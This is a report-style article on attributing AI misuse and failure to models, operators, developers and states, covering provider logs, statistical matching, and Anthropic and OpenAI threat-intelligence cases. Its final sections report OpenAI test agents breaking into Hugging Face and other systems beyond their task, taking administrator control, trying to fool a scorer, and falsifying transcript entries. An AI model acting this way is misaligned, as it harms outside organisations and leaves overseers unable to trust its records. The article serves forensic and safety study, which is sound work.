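# Forensic evidence for attributing AI misuse or failure to a model, developer or state

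## What an attribution must show and which traces exist

In AI incident investigations, attribution is a reasoned finding that links an incident to a model, the people who ran it, the organisation that built it, or a state. The incident may be a fraud, a network break-in, a forged recording, or damage that an AI system caused without anyone asking it to. Attribution helps the company that runs the model decide which account to close, a victim decide whom to sue, and a government decide, where it has to, whether to confront another government.

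The work is still young and borrows from digital forensics, the recovery and interpretation of evidence from computers, and from the practice of tracing hackers. In *FALC*, Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues (2026) catalogued the traces that AI systems leave. They judged that established methods work fairly well for the documents and infrastructure around a model, but they found no adequate method for most questions about the model itself.

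### The chain from harm to state

In a full attribution, investigators first tie a harmful output or action to a particular model. They then identify the operator, meaning the person or group that set the model to work, and the organisation the operator served, such as an employer, gang or agency. If the fault lay in the model, the relevant organisation is the developer that trained it. If the organisation acted for a government, investigators also link it to that state. Many investigations can stop earlier. For example, a company that only wants to end an abuse can close the account without identifying the user.

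Each step in an attribution needs its own evidence, because proving one does not prove the next. If investigators prove that a particular model wrote a batch of fraudulent emails, they still have to find out who used it, and the model may have millions of users. Account records may narrow the search to one customer, but a thief may have taken over the account, or it may belong to a relay, a reseller that passes many customers' requests through its own accounts. Even identifying the person who used the model does not establish who paid for the work.

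This separation comes from the study of hacking. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, a 2016 Hoover Institution essay, Lin distinguished the machine behind an intrusion, the human who launched it and the party ultimately responsible. In Lin's example, an attack on a US Defense Department computer comes from the home computer of an 84-year-old woman in Arkansas, which a man in Greece has taken over. He is a Chinese citizen in a Russian crime group whose head is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Someone who knew all of this could still make a case against Greece, China, the gang or Russia, and Lin concluded that the choice among them rests on law and politics as well as on facts. In practice, identifying one of the three can help identify the others. For instance, a machine's location can shorten the list of people who might have used it.

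Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, divide attribution to a state further, into three independent questions: whose system acted, which unit deployed it, and whether the commander knew or should have known what it would do. They scored three cyber operations on the public record. The technical evidence is strong for Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and settled for NotPetya, which spread out of Ukraine in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. It is weak for Volt Typhoon, a campaign inside American infrastructure that US authorities attribute to China. They could not establish the deploying unit or the commander's knowledge in any of the three. Their standard is high because it requires a documented authorisation, which governments seldom publish. Even so, NotPetya shows that answering one question can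 leave another open, since a US indictment names six Russian military intelligence officers but the chain of authorisation above them remains undocumented.

### Misuse and failure

Attributing an AI incident requires considering accidents, because an AI agent (a model connected to tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line) can do harm that no person chose. The OECD's definition of an AI incident accordingly covers harm from the development, use or malfunction of a system. Lin could set accidents aside for cyber incidents, because people normally ask who was behind one only once they suspect foul play.

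*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes misuse, in which a person directed the harm, from failure, in which nobody did. The distinction depends on what the operator wanted, not on how severe the harm was or whether the operator is ultimately liable. In one of the paper's examples, an agent instructed to reduce customer cancellations discovers that guilt-laden messages work and escalates to harassment. The recipient sees much the same thing as if a malicious operator had ordered the harassment, so investigators often can't tell from the harm alone which kind of case they have.

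Misuse and failure require investigators to answer different questions. In a misuse case, they mostly need to establish the operator's identity and intent: who held the account, what they asked for, and on whose behalf. The operator is probably hiding. After a failure, the operator may be easy to find and willing to talk, and the difficulty is explaining why the system acted as it did and who should have prevented it. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the possible causes into the system's design and training, the context it worked in (the task, the tools, the material it read), and errors in how it understood or decided. To test such explanations, they argue, investigators need activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, want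 every inquiry to keep open the possibility that a model worked exactly as built and still produced the harm.

Much of the evidence about a failure is ordinary paperwork. Staeves and colleagues tested their catalogue on the official investigation of the 2018 crash in which an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators in that case examined the responsibility of both the developer and the safety driver. Of the 30 AI-related items in the public file, 26 were documents such as policies, training rules, audits and technical documentation. The other four were sensor data or outputs of the driving system.

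Some cases fall between misuse and failure. For example, a browsing agent may read an instruction that an attacker has planted on a web page and start sending out private data. The attacker directed that harm, but an investigator who follows only the account records will identify an innocent customer. For this reason, Staeves and colleagues hold that investigators can attribute a malicious action by an AI system to a person only once they know what caused it. They rate reconstructing what a system did as feasible with existing techniques, but think that linking those actions to what a user typed needs techniques that do not exist yet. Asking the model why it acted does not solve this problem. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for making AI agents easier to investigate, treats such self-reports as "artifacts requiring explanation, not testimony."

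### Hosted and open-weight models

The evidence investigators can hope to find depends heavily on where the model ran. A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers adjusted during training that set the strength of each connection in the network. The model handles text as tokens, short chunks that are often a word or part of one. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one, and the process repeats. The weights can be copied exactly, and anyone with a copy and enough suitable chips can run the model.

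A hosted model's weights stay on the computers of its provider, the organisation that runs the model and sells access to it. The provider is often also the developer. Customers can use the model through a website or app, or open an account for the API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests and receive answers. Providers commonly charge API customers by the token, so they have a commercial reason to count tokens. Chocron and colleagues assume that a provider stores, for a limited time, the input, output, time, session and account for every request. These records, together with sign-up details, payments and connection data, make up the provider logs.

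These logs record the text that goes in and out of the model, but not what the operator's software does with it afterwards. The victim sees the intrusion or the scam call but cannot tell which account was behind it. In the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, staff were reconstructing an agent's actions while OpenAI was separately investigating an anomaly in one of its own tests, and the attribution emerged only when the two inquiries came together. Chocron and colleagues think ordinary investigation can handle such cases, but they worry about the volume, because each case takes a separate inquiry across several organisations and agents can generate incidents faster than people can investigate them.

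Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. An operator who runs the model on private hardware needs no account, leaves no provider log, and can retrain it to behave differently from the published version. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that developers cannot recall such models and that misuse is harder to trace when they are used outside monitored environments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes among its priorities tools for tracing the origin of harmful models in circulation.

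Logs can still exist when a model's weights are public. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI, which tie requests to customer accounts much as the developers of closed models do. It therefore helps investigators to know whose computers ran the model.

### The traces and who holds them

The table lists the main kinds of trace. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal that a provider places in outputs so that anyone with the key can detect it. Compute means the processing work needed to train or run a model, and the chips that do it.

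| Trace | What it consists of | Link it serves | Who normally holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | Accounts, payments, connections, requests and responses | Action to model; model to operator | The provider |
| Watermarks | A deliberate signal in text, images or audio | Output to model, or at least to its provider | Anyone may have the output; the developer or provider usually has the key |
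| Behaviour | Habits of wording, typical errors, answers to test questions | Output to model; sometimes model to developer | Anyone with enough outputs, or with access to the candidate models |
| Weights | The model's learned numbers | Model to developer, through descent from an earlier model | The developer; anyone, if the weights are public; the operator of a private copy |
| Compute records | Chip purchases, cloud contracts, usage and energy data | Model to the developer that trained it | Cloud companies, chip sellers, energy suppliers and the developer |
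| Traces at the victim | Network addresses, files, messages, commands | Action to operator; sometimes action to model | The victim and its security contractors |

Provider logs are the only trace here that routinely connects a model's output to a customer account, and the company that holds them may itself be under suspicion. Cryptographic sealing can help by revealing whether anyone later altered an entry, but *HANSARD* stresses that it can never prove that the log is complete. No trace in the table is enough by itself to attribute an incident to a state, so investigators add human sources, intercepted communications, the history of earlier operations and geopolitics, all of which Lin considers normal parts of attribution.

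The traces also decay at very different speeds, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank them by how soon they vanish. The contents of the chips' memory may disappear within a single request. The full text the model was given, including any documents it retrieved, is usually gone when the request ends, unless somebody logged it. Logs survive if somebody switched them on. Weights and training data last longest and are often the most useful for explaining a failure, but they tend to stay with the developer, out of reach of the party that first notices the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun show how access limits attribution with an invented case, a financial assistant that steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider, with full access, can trace the behaviour to poisoned training examples with high confidence. The firm that deployed the assistant reaches medium confidence. An outside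 regulator, who sees only outputs, cannot tell a corrupted model from corrupted inputs. These confidence levels are part of the invented case and nobody has measured them, but their order is hard to dispute.

### How much a match proves

Testing watermarks, behaviour or weights shows investigators whether there is a match, but does not name the source. A test can miss the true source or match the wrong one. The false positive rate is how often it reports a match when there is none. Designers can set both error rates in advance. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) does this for tests of whether a given model wrote a text, and one of its two main ways of controlling the rates is to set a minimum text length.

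A false positive rate of 1% does not make a match 99% certain. How much to believe a match depends also on how plausible the flagged model was beforehand. The likelihood ratio keeps these two things apart. It is the probability of the evidence under one explanation divided by its probability under another, and it enters the calculation like this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the test, and posterior odds are the odds after it. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025) treats the likelihood ratio as the logically correct framework for weighing evidence. The guide explains the standard that includes ISO's *Forensic sciences* (2025), which covers interpreting findings.

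Suppose 20 models are equally likely to have written a text, and a test flags the true model 95% of the time and any other model 1% of the time. An investigator tests one model and gets a positive result. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.01 = 95. The prior odds were 1 to 19, so the posterior odds are 95 to 19, or 5 to 1, a probability of about 83% that this model wrote the text.

That figure assumes the true model is on the list. If there is a 30% chance that it is not (for example, because it is a private model or an unknown retrained copy), each candidate starts at 3.5% instead of 5%. The prior odds become 0.035 to 0.965, and the same hit gives a probability of about 78%.

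Testing all 20 candidates removes some of the doubt. If only one tests positive and the errors are independent, the probability that it is the source rises to 99% when the list is complete. With the 30% chance that the source is missing from the list, the probability reaches only about 91%, and nearly all of the remaining doubt comes from the possibility that the source is a model nobody tested.

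A longer list of candidates makes attribution much harder. *Quantifying the strength of firearms comparisons based on error rate studies* considers a database search over 100,000 guns, each equally likely to have fired the shot. Even a likelihood ratio of 10,000 leaves odds of only about 1 to 10 that any one gun fired it.

The error rate also depends on which other models are used to measure it. A test might give a hit for the true model 95% of the time, for unrelated models 1% of the time, and for a close relative retrained from the same weights 50% of the time. The likelihood ratio against that relative is 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9, so a hit is only weak evidence for the true model over the relative.

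Doubt also accumulates along the chain. If each of the four steps from harm to state has a 90% chance of being right, given that the earlier steps are right, the whole chain has about a 66% chance of being right. Investigators can do better only when they have direct evidence for a later step, such as an intercepted order or a confession.

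## Account and usage records kept by AI providers

Providers can search their own logs without asking anyone's permission, and they have made many public attributions of AI misuse. The largest published set of cases is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives each group it tracks a number with the prefix GTG, for "Generative Threat Group".

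### From a suspicious request to a group of accounts

An investigation often starts with a classifier, an automated filter that flags or blocks dangerous requests. In May 2026 one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades immunity. Staff then investigated who was behind the request. Other cases start with a tip. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates Russia's Wagner Group, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI gave Anthropic the lead for a network in Kenya. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based fraud ring that OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp.

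Investigators next look for other accounts that belong to the same people. Users who expect to lose accounts tend to keep several. One person in rural Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and two linked Iranian surveillance units had 16. Accounts can be linked by a shared server, network address, reused file of instructions or peculiar output format. Linking accounts is generally easier than identifying who runs them. Anthropic found a second group of accounts behind a Chinese operation that monitored dissidents because both groups used the same infrastructure. It had high confidence that one actor ran both groups, but only medium confidence that this actor was a contractor with government clients.

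Some shared features prove little. Two of three related Chinese police and state security cases involved the same exit point of a commercial VPN, a service that hides a customer's internet address by routing traffic through its own servers. Unrelated customers can share an exit point, so a match is little more than a reason to investigate further.

A bank has usually checked who holds a card, so payment data should be better evidence. However, Anthropic's case studies mention payment details mainly when actors had falsified or hidden them, using stolen cards, virtual cards and disposable email addresses. None of the case studies identifies an actor through a payment record, though the company may have withheld such details.

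Network addresses can also mislead. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, Russia or Iran, so users there connect through VPNs or rented servers abroad, and the log shows the server's address instead of theirs. Providers do sometimes name a country of origin. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes accounts "originating in Russia" that promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel. Even a correct location does not show whether the users were officials, contractors or enthusiasts.

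### From the accounts to a person and an employer

The language of a user's prompts can help indicate where an account originated. OpenAI's *"Data Center Bandwagon" Campaign* (2026) describes users who wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese and asked for social media posts in which they posed as Americans. OpenAI concluded that the accounts "likely" originated in China. The combination is stronger evidence than the language alone, because many people outside China write Simplified Chinese but few of them have a reason to pose as various Americans complaining about data centres.

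Prompts are usually the most revealing record. Members of three Iranian propaganda operations registered with foreign phone numbers and connected through VPNs, but repeatedly told Claude their location, institution and job. They also had it produce documents with the institutions' branding in the footer. Users have a practical reason to disclose such details, because a model can't draft a ministry's planning document very well without knowing which ministry it is for. Anthropic checked the disclosures against public sources and named the three institutions.

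In one Chinese espionage case, Anthropic placed the operators in Changsha and identified two as computing undergraduates at a university in Hunan. One had interned at the security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. Anthropic published no source for these details.

Users also lie or boast to models about who they are and who funds them. A China-based user drafting plans for an anti-torpedo system claimed to be a manufacturer in the US defence sector, and Anthropic could not tie the work to any organisation. A Russian team building attack drones said it had money from the Ministry of Defence, but Anthropic could not verify this and judged the team to be freelancers.

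Investigators therefore look for evidence outside the logs that matches them. In one case, text that Claude had generated appeared word for word on the X account of Sputnik Africa, a Russian state outlet. In the Central African case, All Eyes on Wagner independently confirmed who the people were. In a third case, about 70 fake news sites shared one hosting setup, and Anthropic published the identifier so that others could check that the sites belonged together. Anthropic traced the sites to LKM Company, a French advertising agency, but found no evidence that a government had directed the work and could not confirm which customers had paid for it.

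Anthropic grades many of these judgements as low, medium or high confidence. It doesn't say what probability each grade represents, so a reader can't tell how likely a judgement is to be correct, or whether "high" means the same in a propaganda case as in an espionage case.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-known attribution from account data is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group, GTG-1002, using the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to break into networks. Over ten days, Anthropic mapped the operation, banned accounts and notified victims. The group had targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broken into a handful. Anthropic estimated that the AI carried out 80 to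 90% of the tactical work. In its summary of the report (2025), the company expressed "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group.

Anthropic's full report explains at length how the attack worked but gives no grounds for attributing it to China. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025) noted that Anthropic had neither disclosed how it identified the hackers nor named any of the 30 targets.

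Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, gave some of the grounds for linking the hacking campaign to the Chinese state in an interview for CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. The group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored hackers, and its targets matched what Klein would expect China's Ministry of State Security to want. Activity in the usage logs fell mostly between 9am and 6pm, with none at weekends and an apparent break on a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was more evidence that he could not disclose.

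The overlap with earlier operations is probably the strongest of these clues, if it is specific, but it depends on the earlier attributions being right. The targets would interest several governments and some criminals. The office hours suggest a salaried worker but don't identify the employer, and China shares its time zone with Taiwan, Singapore, the Philippines and other places. The holiday helps to separate China from some of these. An impostor could imitate all of the timing by choosing when to work, and CyberScoop treated this evidence as circumstantial.

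The lack of evidence annoyed security professionals, who complained mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical details, such as attackers' server addresses or traces of their tools, that let other defenders check whether the same people have attacked them. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, compared Anthropic's report unfavourably with a recent advisory on Chinese espionage from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its foreign partners, which included detailed indicators. The researcher Kevin Beaumont said on LinkedIn that the report contained nothing actionable. In The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, a security consultant complained that the report lacked even an "attribution hint".

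Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. Those organisations could look for the same attackers in their own records. Indicators help a victim recognise the campaign, but they would not have settled whether China was behind it. To attribute the campaign to a state, an outsider would also need to see its overlap with earlier Chinese operations, which Anthropic has not published.

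Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, raised a different doubt in the same article. Chinese state hackers have private models, so it seemed odd that they would choose a closely monitored American one, and Saade suspected that they wanted to be seen. The objection was reasonable in 2025 but looks weaker after Anthropic's 2026 report, which describes people with apparent links to the Chinese, Russian and Iranian states using Claude for many kinds of routine work, though this evidence also comes from Anthropic.

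China rejected the accusation. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), Lin said he was not familiar with the specifics, called such accusations groundless and without evidence, and said that China opposes hacking. The denial is weak evidence, since Beijing would presumably have issued one whether or not the charge was true. But his narrower point, that Anthropic had shown the public no evidence, was much the same as that of the Western critics.

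The public has a detailed account of an intrusion campaign, but it has only Anthropic's word that these Claude accounts carried out the attacks and that a Chinese state-sponsored group was using them. Attribution depends on both claims. Even simple numbers are hard for outsiders to check. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected a claim that the AI had made thousands of requests per second, changing it to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second".

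### GTG-20006 and the match with Microsoft

Anthropic published more evidence in 2026 about GTG-20006, an espionage operation that it associates with Russia. The operators targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, including ministries, embassies, intelligence bodies and defence companies. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components and targeted the WhatsApp accounts of at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

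Anthropic describes one operator as a Russian speaker with the handle "JackPoterz", whose methods and targets are "consistent with Russian state-nexus espionage". It says its attribution is consistent with public reporting linking the actor to Midnight Blizzard. Midnight Blizzard is Microsoft's name for a hacking group that the US and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service.

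Anthropic states no level of confidence here, though it does in several other cases in the same report. "Consistent with" is also a modest claim, since the same evidence might fit other explanations equally well.

Outsiders can test part of this case. Anthropic named the group's malware and published indicators of compromise. It also pointed to a July 2026 Microsoft report on CaptiveCrunch, a technique GTG-20006 had used, in which attackers take over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests' devices. A defender can compare the two companies' reports with what happened on a victim's network. The public can't check whether the Claude accounts belonged to these hackers, whether JackPoterz was one of them, or whether they worked for the Russian state.

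The match with Microsoft is stronger evidence if the two companies reached their conclusions separately. Threat teams routinely share intelligence, and Anthropic says it did so in these cases. If one company learned the group's identity from the other, its report would not be independent evidence of that identity.

Matching malware across intrusions may also become harder. GTG-20006 had AI agents check which of its tools security products recognised and rebuild those. Investigators often connect intrusions through recurring code, and they will find less of it if attackers can replace their tools this easily. Anthropic has also stopped treating an attacker's skill as a reliable clue to identity.

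### OpenAI's Russian and Iranian cases

OpenAI announced on October 8, 2026 that it had banned accounts behind two influence campaigns. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian users mostly wanted ChatGPT to write progress reports for unspecified superiors. OpenAI was therefore reading the operation's internal reports, which investigators rarely see.

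The operatives reported to a boss, which gave them reasons to exaggerate. OpenAI compared their claims with what it could find elsewhere and found that they had taken credit for events they did not cause. In one memo, they said they had impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet had reported one such event. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

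The same users ran a front organisation, the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russians appeared to control it through a fabricated identity. Its local employees apparently did honest research and did not know whom they were working for. An investigator who started from the centre's publications would have found real people in Latin America who could truthfully deny any connection to Russia.

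The Iranian users invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles under their names. OpenAI thought the activity was consistent with a commercial firm running a campaign for hire, but could not identify the firm and had not established that it had a government client. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) nevertheless presented this case and a Russian one as an illustration of how "state actors" exploit AI tools.

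In NPR's and Antoniuk's reports, OpenAI used hedges such as "appeared" and gave no confidence level. Anyone can see the articles, the fake authors' pages, the research centre and the press report from Peru. NBC News found at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors on a single site, Middle East Monitor. But linking this material to ChatGPT accounts, and those accounts to Russia or Iran, depends on records that OpenAI holds. The memos' recipients are unspecified, so there is also no public evidence of which Russian body, if any, gave the orders.

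### Stolen keys, relays and missing content

All of these cases depend on the account holder being the person who used the account, but a stolen API key lets someone else use it. An API key is a secret code that a customer's software sends with each request so that the provider knows whom to bill. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion group, took AI keys from companies they had broken into and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A French-speaking hacktivist who targeted European political parties, media and think tanks operated for a month using only stolen keys. Anthropic lists "cover" as one benefit to the thief, because the activity points to the key's rightful owner.

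Although the intruders used stolen keys, Anthropic could still report their language, tools and targets, and in the ShinyHunters case some aliases, presumably because these appeared in the requests. It did not name the hacktivist. A stolen key makes the billing record misleading, but investigators can still use the content of the requests to separate the thief's activity from the customer's.

A relay resells access to a model and sends many customers' requests through one account. One of Anthropic's biology cases began with an account that somebody had created with a randomly generated email address shortly before using it. A scientist drafted a grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, through the account in about an hour. Staff found that the account was a relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with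 Claude in a few days. The logins came through proxies that a banned account farm also used, so the connection records identified the reseller's infrastructure but not the scientist. Anthropic knew about the scientist only from the application, which described a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities.

Resellers can also make it unclear which model acted. One Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude and secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model. Anthropic accuses two Chinese developers of passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and collecting the answers for distillation. A user's sincere statement about which model they used is therefore not conclusive.

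The third obstacle is zero data retention, under which a service does not store the content of requests and responses. Customers with confidential material have legitimate reasons to use it, but investigators may later know that an account was active and have no way to see what its user requested.

The chikungunya request led Anthropic to a platform that sent its users' traffic through the United States and used a zero-data-retention service to hide the content. The platform served dozens of life-science researchers, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer its models. Anthropic seems to have learned this much because the platform's developers had also used Claude through other accounts, outside that service, and had discussed their customers there. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back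 within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through zero-retention partners. Anthropic now argues that providers need at least basic data retention to detect this kind of misuse.

Each provider also sees only its own part of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports a growing number of actors who appear to use several companies' models. Some of the work leaves no provider logs. For example, a China-based researcher who used Claude to help build software for attacking air defences also ran a private model on an internal network.

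Finally, a provider may know more than it is willing to publish. In its five biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of the research institutions and their countries because it thought that identifying the people involved or their laboratories could put them at risk. They are working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. This is a good reason, particularly when the same research might serve either a vaccine or a weapon. But withholding the names prevents outside experts from checking some of the most serious claims in the report, such as the claim that researchers presented as civilians planned to do the chikungunya work at a military institute. Anthropic did share its findings on that case with government authorities and the other AI companies affected.

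## Tracing two AI failures of 2026 to their developers

In July 2026, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each acted against an outside organisation during testing by its own developer. Each company's records implicated the company itself. Because each company was the model's developer, provider and operator, identifying the model would also have revealed who was running it, but neither victim could identify the model.

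### What Hugging Face could work out alone

The intruder ran commands inside Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, before it knew who was responsible. By then its staff had a log of more than 17,000 actions and knew how the intruder had got in and which credentials it had touched. They had also concluded that an autonomous AI agent system had run the whole operation, probably using software built for security research.

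Most of the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI research model that only a small number of the company's staff used. Hugging Face could not identify it and wrongly guessed that it was either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model with no restrictions. Even a good method for recognising models by their behaviour would probably have failed, because outsiders had no samples from this model to compare. Hugging Face also assumed it was dealing with an attacker, and a log of commands could hardly have shown that no person had ordered the break-in.

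Hugging Face, the victim, used AI to analyze its log of the attack. Staff first sent the log to commercial hosted models, which blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company. Hugging Face estimates that the analysis took hours instead of days.

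Hugging Face later published a fuller reconstruction. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by the blogger skybrian, quotes its figure of about 17,600 actions. Staff recovered these from the agent's logs on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs. The extra detail improved the chronology, but OpenAI supplied the model's name.

### How OpenAI made the link

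OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the incident on July 17, as a customer asking whether the intruder had reached its data. Two days later, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff connected the activity to a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit software flaws, but saw no link to Hugging Face.

The agents that set off this alert were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI treats that attack as separate from the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The company therefore discovered its part in the break-in while investigating a different incident, and might have taken much longer to discover it if the agents had not attacked its own systems.

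The companies linked the break-in to OpenAI on July 20. OpenAI's investigators had found that the agents had been keeping files in an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The files included Hugging Face credentials, so OpenAI contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the break-in. It had also found the same storage account during its investigation, along with the hostname (the network name) of an OpenAI server.

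The shared credentials were only suggestive, because the agents had found some Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where another intruder could also have found them. The storage account was more specific, and the hostname pointed directly to OpenAI, though on its own it could have meant that criminals had taken over an OpenAI server. It is hard to think of an innocent explanation for all three matches, especially because the two companies had collected their evidence separately.

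The programmer Simon Willison built a timeline from a video of OpenAI's talk about the incident. In his simpler version, OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and heard that they had already been revoked. OpenAI is more cautious in its report, where it says that the credentials made a connection possible and that the other two matches supported it.

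On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that two of its models had caused the break-in. It named GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells to the public, and described the other as a more capable pre-release model. Both were running with reduced safeguards for the test.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On June 27, a monitoring alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using an internal system as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of the same system. OpenAI's later investigation traced the takeover to agents in the test. The company took the system offline and resumed its cyber tests on July 7, the day before the events that led to the break-in began. OpenAI acknowledges that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

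### If OpenAI had stayed silent

Hugging Face would still have had the hostname and the storage account. It is unclear whether its staff had recognised the hostname as OpenAI's before July 20. If they had, they could have confronted OpenAI or passed the lead to the law enforcement agencies they had already told about the break-in.

Investigators who followed the other leads to subscriber records would have found more victims. The storage account belonged to a user whose password or key the agents had found exposed online. The agents had also worked from a container, a kind of rented workspace, on the cloud service Modal. The container belonged to a Modal customer whose application they had hacked.

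Outsiders might have suspected OpenAI, but they would have struggled to show which models had acted, that the agents were taking a test, or that nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Those facts came from OpenAI's internal records. Without those records, a break-in through an OpenAI server could have looked like the work of a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service.

OpenAI's admission is strong evidence because a company has little reason to claim falsely that its models broke into another company, and Hugging Face's own records matched the admission. This attribution is much easier to trust than Anthropic's attribution of the 2025 espionage campaign to China, because Anthropic held nearly all the evidence in that case and China denied everything. However, a company that admits an incident can still play down its causes or extent, so an outside investigation was more useful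 for establishing these.

### The METR and Redwood investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at the company's offices, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

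The researchers worked mainly from a copy of the message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and a set of about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, often over many millions of tokens. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, which let them reconstruct which agents had done what. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were running on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, though the researchers could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

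Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's July announcement had instead described models going after the test's solutions. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were already confident of this. The evidence was in the agents' recorded reasoning, which Hugging Face could not have seen.

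For the first two visits, the researchers worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could learn little from this sample about agents that used the board but stayed out of the attack. After the researchers pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents whose records mentioned the board. Some of these transcripts were also in the first batch.

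To check how complete their data was, the researchers drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in the data were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though the data captured only a little over 90% of it because many transcripts had gaps.

An investigator could use this check wherever two sets of records describe the same events, but a sample of 100 gives only a rough answer. If the true share were 90%, the result could easily fall anywhere from about 84% to 96%. The check also misses what agents communicated through outside services, where they sometimes exchanged files. The researchers believe these services carried a small minority of the communication.

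The transcripts also gave only approximate start and end times for each run, and none for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available, so the researchers estimated them and checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved exact times. The estimates are probably good enough to follow the attack hour by hour, but less reliable for deciding which of two agents acted first.

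They also had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. This was a reasonable precaution with a model that had just broken into another company, but it ruled out testing whether the model would do so again.

### Evidence the agents could change

The agents had tried to falsify the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found clear signs of false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The agents wrongly believed that the test's scorer would read their transcripts, and they were trying to deceive it. The researchers saw no sign that the agents were also trying to deceive human investigators. All the false entries the researchers found were small, obvious trials.

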